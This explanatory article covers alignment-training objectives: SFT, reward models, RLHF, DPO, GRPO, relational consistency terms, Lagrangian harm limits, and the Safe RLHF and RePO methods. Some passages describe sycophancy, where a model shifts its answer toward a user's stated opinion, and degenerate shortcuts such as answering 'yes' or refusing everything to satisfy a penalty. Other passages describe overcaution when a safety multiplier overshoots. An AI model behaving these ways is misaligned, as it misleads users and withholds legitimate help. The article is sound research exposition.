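# Per-Example and Population-Level Objectives in Alignment Training

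## What it means to train on each example separately

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of writing. They then train it further to follow instructions, give answers people prefer and decline dangerous requests. The part of this later training that shapes the model's conduct is called alignment training. It needs an objective, which is a formula that turns the model's behaviour into a single number. An optimiser raises or lowers that number by adjusting the model's parameters.

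Most objectives in use are per-example objectives, which score the model's behaviour on one example at a time and add up the scores. But some properties developers care about depend on several answers together, such as the share of requests a model refuses, the gap in accuracy between two groups of users, or whether a question gets the same answer when someone rewords it. A term in the objective that captures such a property is a population-level term, and computing it requires the model's outputs on several examples. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace several persistent failures of language models to scoring each input by itself.

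### The standard objectives

A model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$.

Supervised fine-tuning starts from a dataset $D$ of prompts paired with good responses, and raises the log-probability of each target:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

A model writes token by token, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the original training on raw text uses the same loss. Here, however, developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to answer users rather than imitate them. An example with a one-token answer contributes −0.69 if the model gives that answer a probability of 0.5, and −3.0 if the probability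 is 0.05.

Good targets are expensive to write, and people find it easier to say which of two responses they like better. A reward model learns from such verdicts. It is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score $r_\phi(x,y)$, and its usual training loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that a judge prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, training lowers

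$$-\sum_{(x,y_c,y_r)\in D} \log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A reward model that scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one predicts the verdict with probability 0.88 and incurs a loss of 0.13. If it scores the chosen response two points below, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. As Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, the formula also assumes that preferences contain no cycles. Lambert calls the expression inside the sum the "per-example loss", where an example consists of one prompt, two responses and a verdict.

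Reinforcement learning puts the scores to work. The language model writes its own responses, the reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

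The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty, which discourages the model's distribution of responses from moving away from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets its strength. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own responses. Because the divergence is an average over responses, a trainer can easily apply the penalty to each one separately by subtracting $\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ from its reward. If a response has become four times as likely as it was under the reference model, its reward falls by about $1.39\beta$.

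*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without the penalty the language model may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. Lambert reports that many developers now turn the penalty off when they train reasoning on problems with checkable answers.

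The same paper by Rafailov and colleagues showed how to skip both the separate reward model and the sampling. The penalised objective has an exact solution for any reward: the best policy is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward quantity $Z(x)$, which would require a sum over every possible response, is the same for both responses to a prompt. It therefore cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other, as the Bradley-Terry loss does. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation:

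$$-\sum_{(x,y_c,y_r)\in D} \log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, giving more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. This weight is also computed from the pair alone. Later variants mostly change the function applied to the bracketed term. For example, identity preference optimisation, which Raheja and Pochhi describe, replaces the log-sigmoid with the squared distance between the bracketed term and 1, but the loss is still a sum over pairs.

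### A test for separability

A reader who meets an unfamiliar objective can ask one question of it: can one compute the loss on this example without the model's output on any other? An example means one prompt with everything that hangs on it, whether that is a target, two responses with a verdict, or a batch of the model's own attempts. In symbols, an objective passes if one can write it as

$$L=\sum_i \ell_i(o_i)$$

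where $o_i$ is the model's behaviour on example $i$ and nothing else.

All the objectives above can be computed one example at a time. Supervised fine-tuning needs the probability of one target. The reward-model loss needs the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and direct preference optimisation needs the probabilities of two responses under the model and its frozen reference. Reinforcement learning needs responses to one prompt, with their rewards and log-ratios.

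An average loss over a dataset still counts as a per-example objective, because it is a sum divided by a fixed number, and each example's contribution to that sum doesn't depend on the others. If the loss on one example in a hundred falls from 2 to 1, that lowers the average by 0.01 whether the model does well or badly on the other ninety-nine. The gradient, the direction in which the optimiser moves the parameters, is likewise an average of the gradients for each example.

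With a penalty on the squared distance between the model's refusal rate and a target of 10%, the effect of changing one answer depends on the model's other answers. Suppose again that there are a hundred prompts and the model switches from answering one of them to refusing it. If it was refusing 5% of prompts before, the penalty falls from 0.0025 to 0.0016. If it was refusing 20%, the penalty rises from 0.0100 to 0.0121. The dependence arises because the penalty squares the distance between the average and the target. If it instead added a fixed amount for each refusal, the switch would have the same effect whatever the model did on the other prompts.

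An objective can group data and still treat each example separately. To train the reward model for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system from OpenAI, people ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs that share a prompt are highly correlated, and Lambert explains that scattering them through the dataset made the reward model overfit. The developers therefore kept all the pairs for a prompt together and averaged their losses, so that each prompt made one contribution that depended on no other prompt.

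None of this means that a model trained on a separable objective treats its prompts separately. All examples share one set of parameters. A small step of size $\eta$ that reduces the loss $\ell_1$ on one example changes the loss $\ell_2$ on another by roughly

$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell_1\cdot\nabla\ell_2$$

so it helps when the two gradients point in similar directions and hurts when they oppose each other. Two wordings of one question will presumably tend to have similar gradients, and a model that learns to answer one will often answer the other as well. Without such spillover a model could not generalise at all. The spillover is a by-product, though. Nothing in the sum measures whether the two answers agree, so if they come apart the optimiser receives no signal about the disagreement as such, only about whichever answers score badly.

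If a model answers every prompt correctly, the choice between per-example and population-level objectives stops mattering, because correct answers to two wordings of the same question already agree. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that per-example training can produce consistent behaviour if, among other conditions, the training data are broad enough. The choice matters while the model still makes mistakes, and on prompts for which nobody has supplied a target or a verdict.

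### Aggregate and relational terms

Population-level terms come in two forms. The first, an aggregate term, depends on an average, a rate or a worst case over a distribution or a group, and cannot be split into separate scores for each example. Examples include the squared penalty on the refusal rate, the difference in accuracy between two groups of users, and the error rate of the worst-performing group.

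A relational term scores the outputs for a few related inputs together. For two prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$ with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, it is a function $c(x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2)$, which might return 0 if the responses agree and −1 if they conflict. Such a term can penalize sycophancy, where a model shifts its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want. A flattering verdict on an essay may be reasonable on its own, but the sycophancy shows when the same model judges the same essay less favourably after the user claims to dislike it.

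A relational term passes the test if an example is redefined as a pair of prompts. This is convenient in practice, since a trainer can feed pairs to the optimiser just as easily as single prompts. The same redefinition doesn't work for an aggregate term, because the "example" would have to include the whole group. The distinction between per-example and population-level objectives is meaningful only if an example remains one prompt and its attachments.

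The same property can sometimes be scored either per example or in aggregate. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trains models to state a confidence $q$ with each answer. Part of the reward is minus the squared gap between $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that states a confidence of 0.8 loses 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so the penalty can be computed from a single answer. The paper also evaluates the trained models with expected calibration error, which sorts many answers into ten bins by stated confidence. The error is the average gap between the mean confidence in each bin and the share of its answers that were correct, with each bin weighted by its size. Expected calibration error would be an aggregate term if it were used as a training objective.

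A small case shows what a per-example score can miss. Take two yes-or-no questions, each in two wordings, and two models.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1, wording 1 | right | right |
| Question 1, wording 2 | right | wrong |
| Question 2, wording 1 | wrong | right |
| Question 2, wording 2 | wrong | wrong |

Both models score 50%. Nor does it help to replace accuracy with log-likelihood. If each model puts probability 0.9 on whatever answer it gives, each has two targets at 0.9 and two at 0.1, and both totals come to −4.82. Any per-example objective that treats the four prompts alike must rank A and B equal. Yet A never contradicts itself and B does so on both questions. The relational score above gives A a 0 on each question and B a −1. (The questions have to be yes-or-no for this to work as stated, since two wrong answers to an open question could also conflict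 with each other.)

A is not necessarily the better model. Someone who tries both wordings on B will see that its answers conflict, but comparing A's answers won't reveal its error on the second question. Suppose also that one group of users asks only the first question and another group only the second. A is then always right for the first group and always wrong for the second, a gap of 100 percentage points, whereas B is right 50% of the time for each. An aggregate term that penalises the gap would favour B, while the relational term favours A. The objective must include accuracy alongside either term, because a model that got all four prompts wrong would have perfect agreement and no gap.

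### The "group" in Group Relative Policy Optimization

A popular algorithm for reinforcement learning has a name that suggests an aggregate term and does not contain one. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, as a variant of an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, that uses less memory. The older algorithm trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect, so that it can judge whether a response did better or worse than expected. GRPO gets its yardstick from the model's other attempts. The model answers the same prompt $G$ times, and each answer receives an advantage

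$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

which sets how strongly training pushes that answer's probability up or down. Say eight attempts at one mathematics problem produce two correct answers, with reward 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

The group in GRPO is a set of attempts at one prompt, and is unrelated to fairness between groups of people. If two communities of users had written the training prompts, GRPO would add up the results from both without comparing them.

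Subtracting the mean as a baseline makes a gradient estimate from a few samples less noisy without changing its expected direction. Some reinforcement learning implementations compute the baseline from a whole batch of different prompts, so the update for one prompt depends on the outputs for others. The objective is still per-example, because the separability test applies to the quantity that training maximises, not to how its gradient is estimated.

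Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective but leaves it separable. Let $p_x$ be the model's chance of answering prompt $x$ correctly. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), the simplest policy-gradient method maximises the average of $p_x$ over prompts, while GRPO approximately maximises the average of $\arcsin\sqrt{p_x}$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) scales the objective as $2\arcsin\sqrt{p_x}$ and shows that, for large groups of samples, a small gain in $p_x$ has weight $1/\sqrt{p_x(1-p_x)}$. This weight is about 4.6 for a prompt the model solves 5% or 95% of the time and 2 for one it solves half the time, so GRPO gives more weight to the hardest and easiest prompts. Each weight depends only on the model's success rate on that prompt, so the objective is still a sum of separate terms,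 one for each prompt.

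## How a term that spans several examples is written and optimised

The score for two wordings of one question is the smallest case of a relational term. Pres and colleagues write the general case as a function $\Phi$ that takes $n$ related prompts with their $n$ responses and returns one number. Training should make its average large:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_1),\,\dots,\,y_n\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_n)}\big[\Phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)\big]$$

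Many of their examples follow one template. A relation $R$ picks out prompts that belong together, and a relation $S$ specifies how their responses must be related. $\Phi$ is −1 if $R$ holds and $S$ fails, and 0 otherwise. For sycophancy, $R$ picks out prompts that ask the same thing but reveal different user preferences, and $S$ requires responses with the same meaning. For factual knowledge, $R$ picks out statements that contradict each other, and $S$ requires opposite verdicts on them. One of the prompts can also be about the model itself. If the model predicts how often it will answer a question correctly, $\Phi$ can compare that prediction with the results of repeated attempts.

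### Three ways to impose the term

Pres and colleagues combine $\Phi$ with a per-example objective, written here as $L(\theta)$, in three ways. One example can illustrate all three. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability 0.8 in one wording and 0.4 in another. Two sampled answers, one for each wording, then conflict with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

A hard constraint maximises $L(\theta)$ only over parameters for which the average of $\Phi$ is 0. Since $\Phi$ never exceeds 0, this means the model never contradicts itself on the given prompts. Such constraints are generally not differentiable, so Pres and colleagues use methods that apply when the model answers. One is rejection sampling, which draws a set of answers and discards the set if they conflict. In the example it would discard 56% of the pairs. Rejection sampling does not change the model's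 parameters, and it needs both wordings of the question, while a user who asks only once provides just one.

A weighted penalty adds the term to the objective:

$$\max_\theta\; L(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi]$$

A policy-gradient algorithm can optimise this sum by using $\Phi$ as a reward shared by all the responses in a set. For any one prompt, this works like an ordinary reward, except that it depends on how the model currently answers the other prompts. In the example, "yes" to the first wording conflicts with 60% of the answers to the second, and "no" conflicts with 40%, so the term pushes the first answer towards "no". On the second wording, "yes" conflicts with 20% of the answers to the first and "no" with 80%, so the push towards "yes" is much stronger. If each probability has its own parameter, the probability of "yes" on the second wording soon passes 0.5, the push on the first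 reverses, and the model ends up answering "yes" to both. This happens whether or not "yes" is correct, because the term favours the answer the model was initially more likely to give.

Projection looks for the distribution $q$ over sets of responses that satisfies the constraint and lies closest to the model's own, and moves the model towards it:

$$\max_\theta\;\Big[L(\theta)-\min_{q\in Q}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\Big]$$

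Here $Q$ contains the distributions under which $\Phi$ averages at least 0. When $\Phi$ takes only the values 0 and −1, the distribution in $Q$ closest to the model's own is the model's distribution with the conflicting sets of answers removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up. A trainer can therefore sample sets of answers and fine-tune on those that agree. Pres and colleagues report that earlier work mostly does a single round of this. In the example, 73% of the pairs kept are yes-yes and 27% are no-no. A model that learns to say "yes" 73% of the time in each wording still answers each wording separately, so its answers agree 60% of the time, up from 44%. A second round would raise agreement to 78%.

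Penalties and projections also work for aggregate terms. *fairret* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) provides both as ways to reduce differences between groups in how often a classifier makes a positive decision. The projection method solves a small optimisation problem at each training step to find the fair set of predictions nearest to the classifier's own, and ten iterations of the solver were enough.

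### Training against a limit

A developer usually knows what limit she wants, say an average harm score of at most 0.05, but not which $\lambda$ would produce it. The Lagrangian method finds that weight during training. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) calls it the constrained method closest to a fixed penalty, because it replaces the fixed coefficient with a multiplier that adapts. The paper's examples of large-scale use include fairness across 100 subgroups and safety thresholds for language models.

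Suppose each response has a reward $r(x,y)$ and a cost $C(x,y)$ that measures harm, and the average cost must not exceed $d$. This is an average constraint. The Lagrangian moves it into the objective:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\lambda\,(C(x,y)-d)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, show that a broad class of methods alternates between two updates:

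1. Hold $\lambda$ still and improve the model, scoring each response by $r-\lambda C$.
2. Hold the model still, estimate its average cost $\hat C$ from sampled responses, and replace $\lambda$ with $\max(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat C-d))$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

If the multiplier $\lambda$ is 2, the limit on the average cost is 0.05, the measured average is 0.08 and the step size is 10, the multiplier rises to 2.3. The score of a response with reward 1.5 and cost 1 then falls from −0.5 to −0.8, while a harmless response with reward 1 keeps its score of 1. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a language model by subtracting the multiplier times the cost from the reward of each sampled response, then running one ordinary update of Proximal Policy Optimization on the result.

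While $\lambda$ stays fixed, the model's update is per-example. The product $\lambda d$ is the same for every response, so it does not affect how responses compare. Without it, the objective is an average over prompts of reward minus weighted cost, with the usual KL penalty. Li and colleagues show that its exact solution is the same reweighting of the reference model that direct preference optimisation starts from, with $r-\lambda C$ in place of the reward. This solution applies to each prompt separately, so prompts influence one another only through $\lambda$. With $\lambda=2.3$ and $\beta=1$, a cost of 1 divides a response's weight by ten, regardless of how the model responds to other prompts.

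Other smooth aggregate terms reduce to weights in much the same way at each training step. If a term is a function $f$ of an average $m$, its gradient is $f'(m)$ times the gradient of $m$. For a squared penalty on the distance between the refusal rate and 10%, the weight on each refusal is $2(m-0.1)$, or −0.1 when the model refuses 5% of prompts and +0.2 when it refuses 20%. The penalty gives every prompt the same weight, so only the per-example part of the objective can favour refusing one prompt over another.

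Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, use the fact that $\lambda$ is the only unknown. They leave the language model frozen, estimate $\lambda$ on a small calibration set by solving a convex problem in one variable, and use $r-\lambda C$ to choose among sampled responses. Their multiplier corresponds to the solution of the constrained problem when the method chooses the best of several complete responses, but they describe the method as a heuristic when it steers individual tokens.

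Fixed example weights, chosen in advance, can replace the aggregate term only in some cases. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the average loss of the worst-off group. They proved that if the loss is convex, some fixed weighting of the examples has the same solution. Neural network losses are not convex, and in a two-example counterexample the best achievable worst-case loss is 0.6 while every fixed weighting gives 1.0. Even where the right weights exist, finding them means solving the original problem. In their experiments, weighting groups by the inverse of their size brought worst-group accuracy within six points of group DRO's on two image datasets. On MultiNLI, where a model labels sentence pairs as entailing, contradicting or neutral, this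 weighting reached 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

An adaptive multiplier can overshoot because it keeps rising until the average cost falls below the limit. By then it may be too large, which makes the model overcautious until the multiplier comes down again. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one player adjusts $x$ to raise the product $xy$ and the other adjusts $y$ to lower it. With simultaneous steps of size $\alpha$, each round multiplies the distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, so with steps of 0.1 the players are 64% further away after a hundred rounds. Standard guarantees cover the average over all rounds, but developers deploy the last model. Li and colleagues propose adding a step that predicts the next gradient, which damps the oscillation. They prove that the last model then converges to the optimum if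 training can choose any distribution of responses. For a neural network, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the optimum, whose size depends on estimation error and on what the network can represent.

### Why small batches mislead

A trainer computes each update from a batch of examples. This introduces no systematic error for a constraint on an average, because the average over a random batch equals the true average in expectation. But taking the maximum, absolute gap or square of batch averages generally gives a biased estimate of the true value.

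If a model's true error rate is 0.5 for each of two groups of users and a batch contains four examples from each group, the larger of the two observed error rates averages about 0.64. The gap between the observed rates averages 27 percentage points, although the true gap is zero. In 73% of such batches, one group has a higher observed error rate purely by chance, and a term that acts on the worse group will act on that group. With 64 examples from each group, the larger rate still averages 0.535.

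*Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves a general version. For a wide class of distances, the expected gap on a sample is at least as large as the true gap. It is strictly larger when the two groups have identical distributions of predictions, unless the model predicts the same thing for everyone. The exception is a warning, because it means that a model can lower the measured gap by making its outputs more uniform. A squared penalty shows how far this can go. If a model refuses a share $m$ of prompts and the target is $t$, the expected penalty on a batch of $n$ is

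$$(m-t)^2+\frac{m(1-m)}{n}$$

The second part is sampling noise, which shrinks as $m$ approaches 0 or 1. With a target of 10%, the sum is smallest at a refusal rate of 4.3% for batches of eight and 9.4% for batches of 64.

The bias can also be downward. Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study objectives that measure the worst-case loss over a family of distributions. One is conditional value at risk, the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest loss. Small batches underestimate it because they usually miss the rare bad examples. If 1% of examples have a loss of 1 and the rest have 0, the average over the worst 1% is 1, but only about one in ten batches of ten examples contains a bad one, so the estimate averages about 0.1. Levy and colleagues prove that the error for this objective shrinks at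 least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, up to a constant, where $n$ is the batch size. In their experiments with linear classifiers on images of digits and on ImageNet, the error was smaller than the bound suggests, and was negligible at batch sizes as small as ten. The harm therefore depends heavily on the term and the data.

The simplest remedy is a larger batch. On census data, Buyl and colleagues found that the average penalty over batches closely matched the penalty on the full test set of 39,133 people once batches reached about 1,024, and they used 4,096 to be safe. Batches of that size take little compute for a small classifier but a lot for a language model that must write a response to each prompt. Levy and colleagues tried an estimator that imitates a large batch while drawing few examples on average. It removed the error but added noise, and in practice it did worse than plain batches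 of a well-chosen size.

Stratified batches, which contain a set number of examples from each group, ensure that no group is missing, but they do not remove the bias by themselves. The trainer can remove the bias from a squared term by multiplying the deviations of two different examples instead of squaring one average. If $z_i$ is 1 when the model refuses prompt $i$ and 0 otherwise, the product $(z_i-t)(z_j-t)$ for two independently drawn prompts has expectation exactly $(m-t)^2$. *Metrizing Fairness* builds its group penalty on the same principle, so each batch must contain at least two members of every group. In a regression experiment with batches of four, training with the corrected penalty quickly reached a low test loss, while training with the uncorrected penalty stalled at a high one after about 500 training examples. Training with the uncorrected penalty needed batches of 50 to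 keep improving.

Another approach carries information from one batch to the next. *Dr. FERMI* (2023) reports that computing its fairness term naively on small batches fails to converge, and rewrites the term as a sum over training examples to get unbiased gradients. For a squared penalty such a rewriting takes one line:

$$(m-t)^2=\max_w\,\big[\,2w(m-t)-w^2\,\big]$$

For any fixed $w$, the right-hand side is linear in $m$, so even a tiny batch gives an unbiased gradient. The best $w$ is $m-t$, so $w$ acts as a running estimate of how far the rate is from its target and plays the same role as a multiplier.

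When the term is a maximum over groups, each group can have its own multiplier. Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight for every group, increase it exponentially with the group's observed losses, and rescale the weights to sum to one. An unlucky batch then shifts the weights slightly but doesn't determine the whole update. An earlier algorithm, which switched to the group that looked worst at each step, was unstable in some of their tests, and the new one added less than 5% to the running time. *FairBatch* (2020) changes how often the trainer draws each example, which in expectation is equivalent to reweighting its loss. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries*, analyse the convex case and prove an error bound that halves when the trainer draws four times as many samples per round. The total number of samples needed for a given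 accuracy stays the same, so larger rounds save time but not data. Some methods give every prompt its own multiplier, which turns an average constraint into a separate constraint on each prompt.

### Degenerate solutions

A model that answers "yes" to everything never changes its answer when someone rewords a question, and a model that refuses everything causes no harm and has the same refusal rate for every group. Both are degenerate solutions. Pres and colleagues mention a milder form, in which a model becomes so conservative that it trivially avoids contradiction.

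Scoring sampled answers for agreement also pushes the model toward a constant answer. Two wordings that each get "yes" 70% of the time have identical distributions, but their sampled answers agree only 58% of the time, so the term keeps rewarding change until the model always gives one answer. A penalty on the divergence between the two distributions avoids this problem because it is zero whenever they match, though a constant answer also satisfies it.

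A penalty can be designed to rule out particular shortcuts. If a classifier approves 40% of one group and 20% of another, approving a tenth as many people in each group shrinks the gap from 20 percentage points to 2. Buyl and colleagues therefore divide each group's rate by the overall rate, so that such scaling doesn't change the penalty. The penalty still falls to zero if the classifier approves everyone or chooses people at random.

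Something else in the objective has to reward good answers. Pres and colleagues suggest either training on $\Phi$ jointly with a standard objective that rewards helpfulness and specificity, or adding it afterwards with a penalty for drifting from the earlier model. The drift penalty discourages collapse, but it penalises moving away from the reference model's confident mistakes as well as from its correct answers. A per-example term can favour the correct answers, provided its weight is large enough. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and contradicts itself on 20% of pairs, and the objective is accuracy minus $\lambda$ times the rate of contradiction. The model scores $0.7-0.2\lambda$. Answering "I don't know" to every question scores zero, which is higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 3.5.

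A model can still meet a fairness requirement in a meaningless way when its objective includes a sensible accuracy term. *Metrizing Fairness* describes an employer who predicts applicants' skill from their university grades, which determine skill for junior applicants but are unrelated to it for senior ones. The most accurate rule uses grades for juniors and predicts the average for every senior. If the employer requires identical distributions of predictions for both age groups, the most accurate rule that meets this requirement is less accurate for juniors and ranks seniors by their grades, which is effectively random with respect to skill.

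### The argument that per-example training is enough

A model that is right on every input needs no population-level term, so a critic can object that developers should just make models more accurate, which scale has done reliably. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have long built symmetries into network architectures or training data, but that the gains were often limited compared with those from scale, and that more general architectures often made the designs obsolete.

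They reply that consistency terms put the structure in a different place. An architecture with built-in symmetries restricts what the network can compute, while $\Phi$ evaluates only the network's behaviour and leaves a general-purpose architecture unchanged. They add that per-example training yields consistency only if the data are broad and have the right regularities, and the model is expressive enough. They think developers have nearly exhausted the data they can easily obtain, while sycophancy and factual inconsistency persist. The distinction between architecture and behaviour is fair, but it does not show that consistency terms will compete better with scaling than earlier hand-made structure did. The conditions on data and models are easier to test.

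The critic's premise also requires every prompt to have one right answer. If a user asks for a coin flip, "heads" is an acceptable reply. A model that always says "heads" is therefore right every time, and improving per-example accuracy would not make its answers vary as a coin's would.

Where right answers exist, Sagawa and colleagues provide evidence for both sides. They trained image and language classifiers until these fitted almost every training example. At that point the average and worst-group objectives have the same optimum, as the critic would predict, and group DRO made little difference on two of three datasets. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task was to recognise blond hair, the worst group's test accuracy was 41.1% with either objective. On a dataset of birds, group DRO raised it from 60.0% to 76.9%. But the models still made mistakes on new examples,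 with an average test accuracy of about 95% on CelebA.

A strong penalty on the size of the network's parameters then limited its capacity, so that it could no longer fit every training example. Ordinary training on CelebA reached 95.7% average accuracy on the training set and 40.4% for the worst group, while group DRO reached 95.0% and 93.4%. On test data, group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy from 37.8% to 86.7% and lowered the average from 95.8% to 93.5%. When a model has to make some mistakes, average accuracy doesn't depend on which groups they fall in, and here the aggregate term shifted them away from the worst group with little loss of average accuracy. Larger models may run short of capacity less often. That would weaken the case for such terms on training data a model can fit, but not on cases the data cover poorly.

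Scale does not help when the scores are wrong. Suppose a reward model adds one point to any answer that agrees with the user's stated opinion. With $\beta=0.5$, the optimum of the per-example objective multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^2$, or about 7.4. This optimum is sycophantic, and a more capable model will only get closer to it. A relational term can detect that the answer changed with the user's opinion, but not which answer was better. Pres and colleagues also warn that a $\Phi$ that comes from a reward model trained on human feedback inherits the weaknesses of that feedback.

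Relational terms are most clearly useful when label coverage is limited. If one wording of a question has a label, a developer can copy it to the other wordings and train on each separately, without a relational term. When none of the wordings has a label, a per-example objective provides no training signal, but $\Phi$ still does. As in the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, $\Phi$ spreads the answer the model already leans towards, so the benefit depends on how often the model's firmer answer is correct.

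Pres and colleagues also consider the objection that $\Phi$ only moves the difficulty from specifying good answers to specifying good relations. They reply that judging whether two responses are consistent is much easier than producing consistent ones, and that current language models can do the judging. That seems right for paraphrases, but a plausible relation can still give the wrong result. Their rule for factual knowledge requires opposite verdicts on contradictory statements. A judge could reasonably mark "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Melbourne is the capital of Australia" as contradictory, since they cannot both be true. The rule would then penalise a model that correctly called both false.

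## Safety limits on average and on every prompt

The best-known average constraint in alignment training is the limit on harm in Safe RLHF, a method of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. Developers had generally used one reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so annotators had to decide how to trade one against the other. Dai and colleagues collected separate judgements of each. The helpfulness judgements train a reward model $R$, and the harm judgements train a cost model $C$.

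The Bradley-Terry loss determines only the differences between scores, so a cost model needs more information to set the boundary between safe and unsafe responses. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* that Dai and colleagues assumed an imaginary response to each prompt with a cost of zero, and treated every "safe" or "unsafe" label as a comparison with it. A positive cost therefore means a response is unsafe. Training maximises helpfulness, minus the usual KL penalty, while a single multiplier enforces the constraint that the average cost is at most zero, $\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le 0$.

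### How safe answers pay for harmful ones

Suppose a model answers ten prompts. Nine answers have a cost of −1 and the tenth, which is harmful, has a cost of +5. The mean is −0.4, so the model meets the limit of zero. Counting only the positive part of each cost, $\max(C,0)$, raises the mean to 0.5, which exceeds the limit.

Peng and colleagues call this effect "safety compensation". It arises because Safe RLHF's cost can be negative, so safe answers can offset harmful ones in the average. The cost behaves like log-odds and can fall without limit. A refusal with a cost of −10 protects people no better than one with a cost of −1, but it offsets ten times as much harm on other prompts. If every harmful answer had a cost of 1 and every other answer a cost of 0, nothing could offset the harm, and the average would be the share of harmful answers.

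While the average is above the limit, lowering the cost of a harmless answer from −1 to −2 counts as much as lowering the cost of a harmful one from 5 to 4. Once the average is below the limit, the multiplier shrinks towards zero and training optimises reward alone, even on prompts where the answers are still harmful. Peng and colleagues observed this when they applied Safe RLHF to a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe, and further training did not make it safer.

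### Penalising only the violations

Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization or RePO, replaces the cost with its positive part:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)-\lambda\max(C(x,y),0)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

An average of nonnegative numbers is zero only if every number is zero. The formula therefore expresses a pointwise constraint, so a very safe answer cannot offset an unsafe one.

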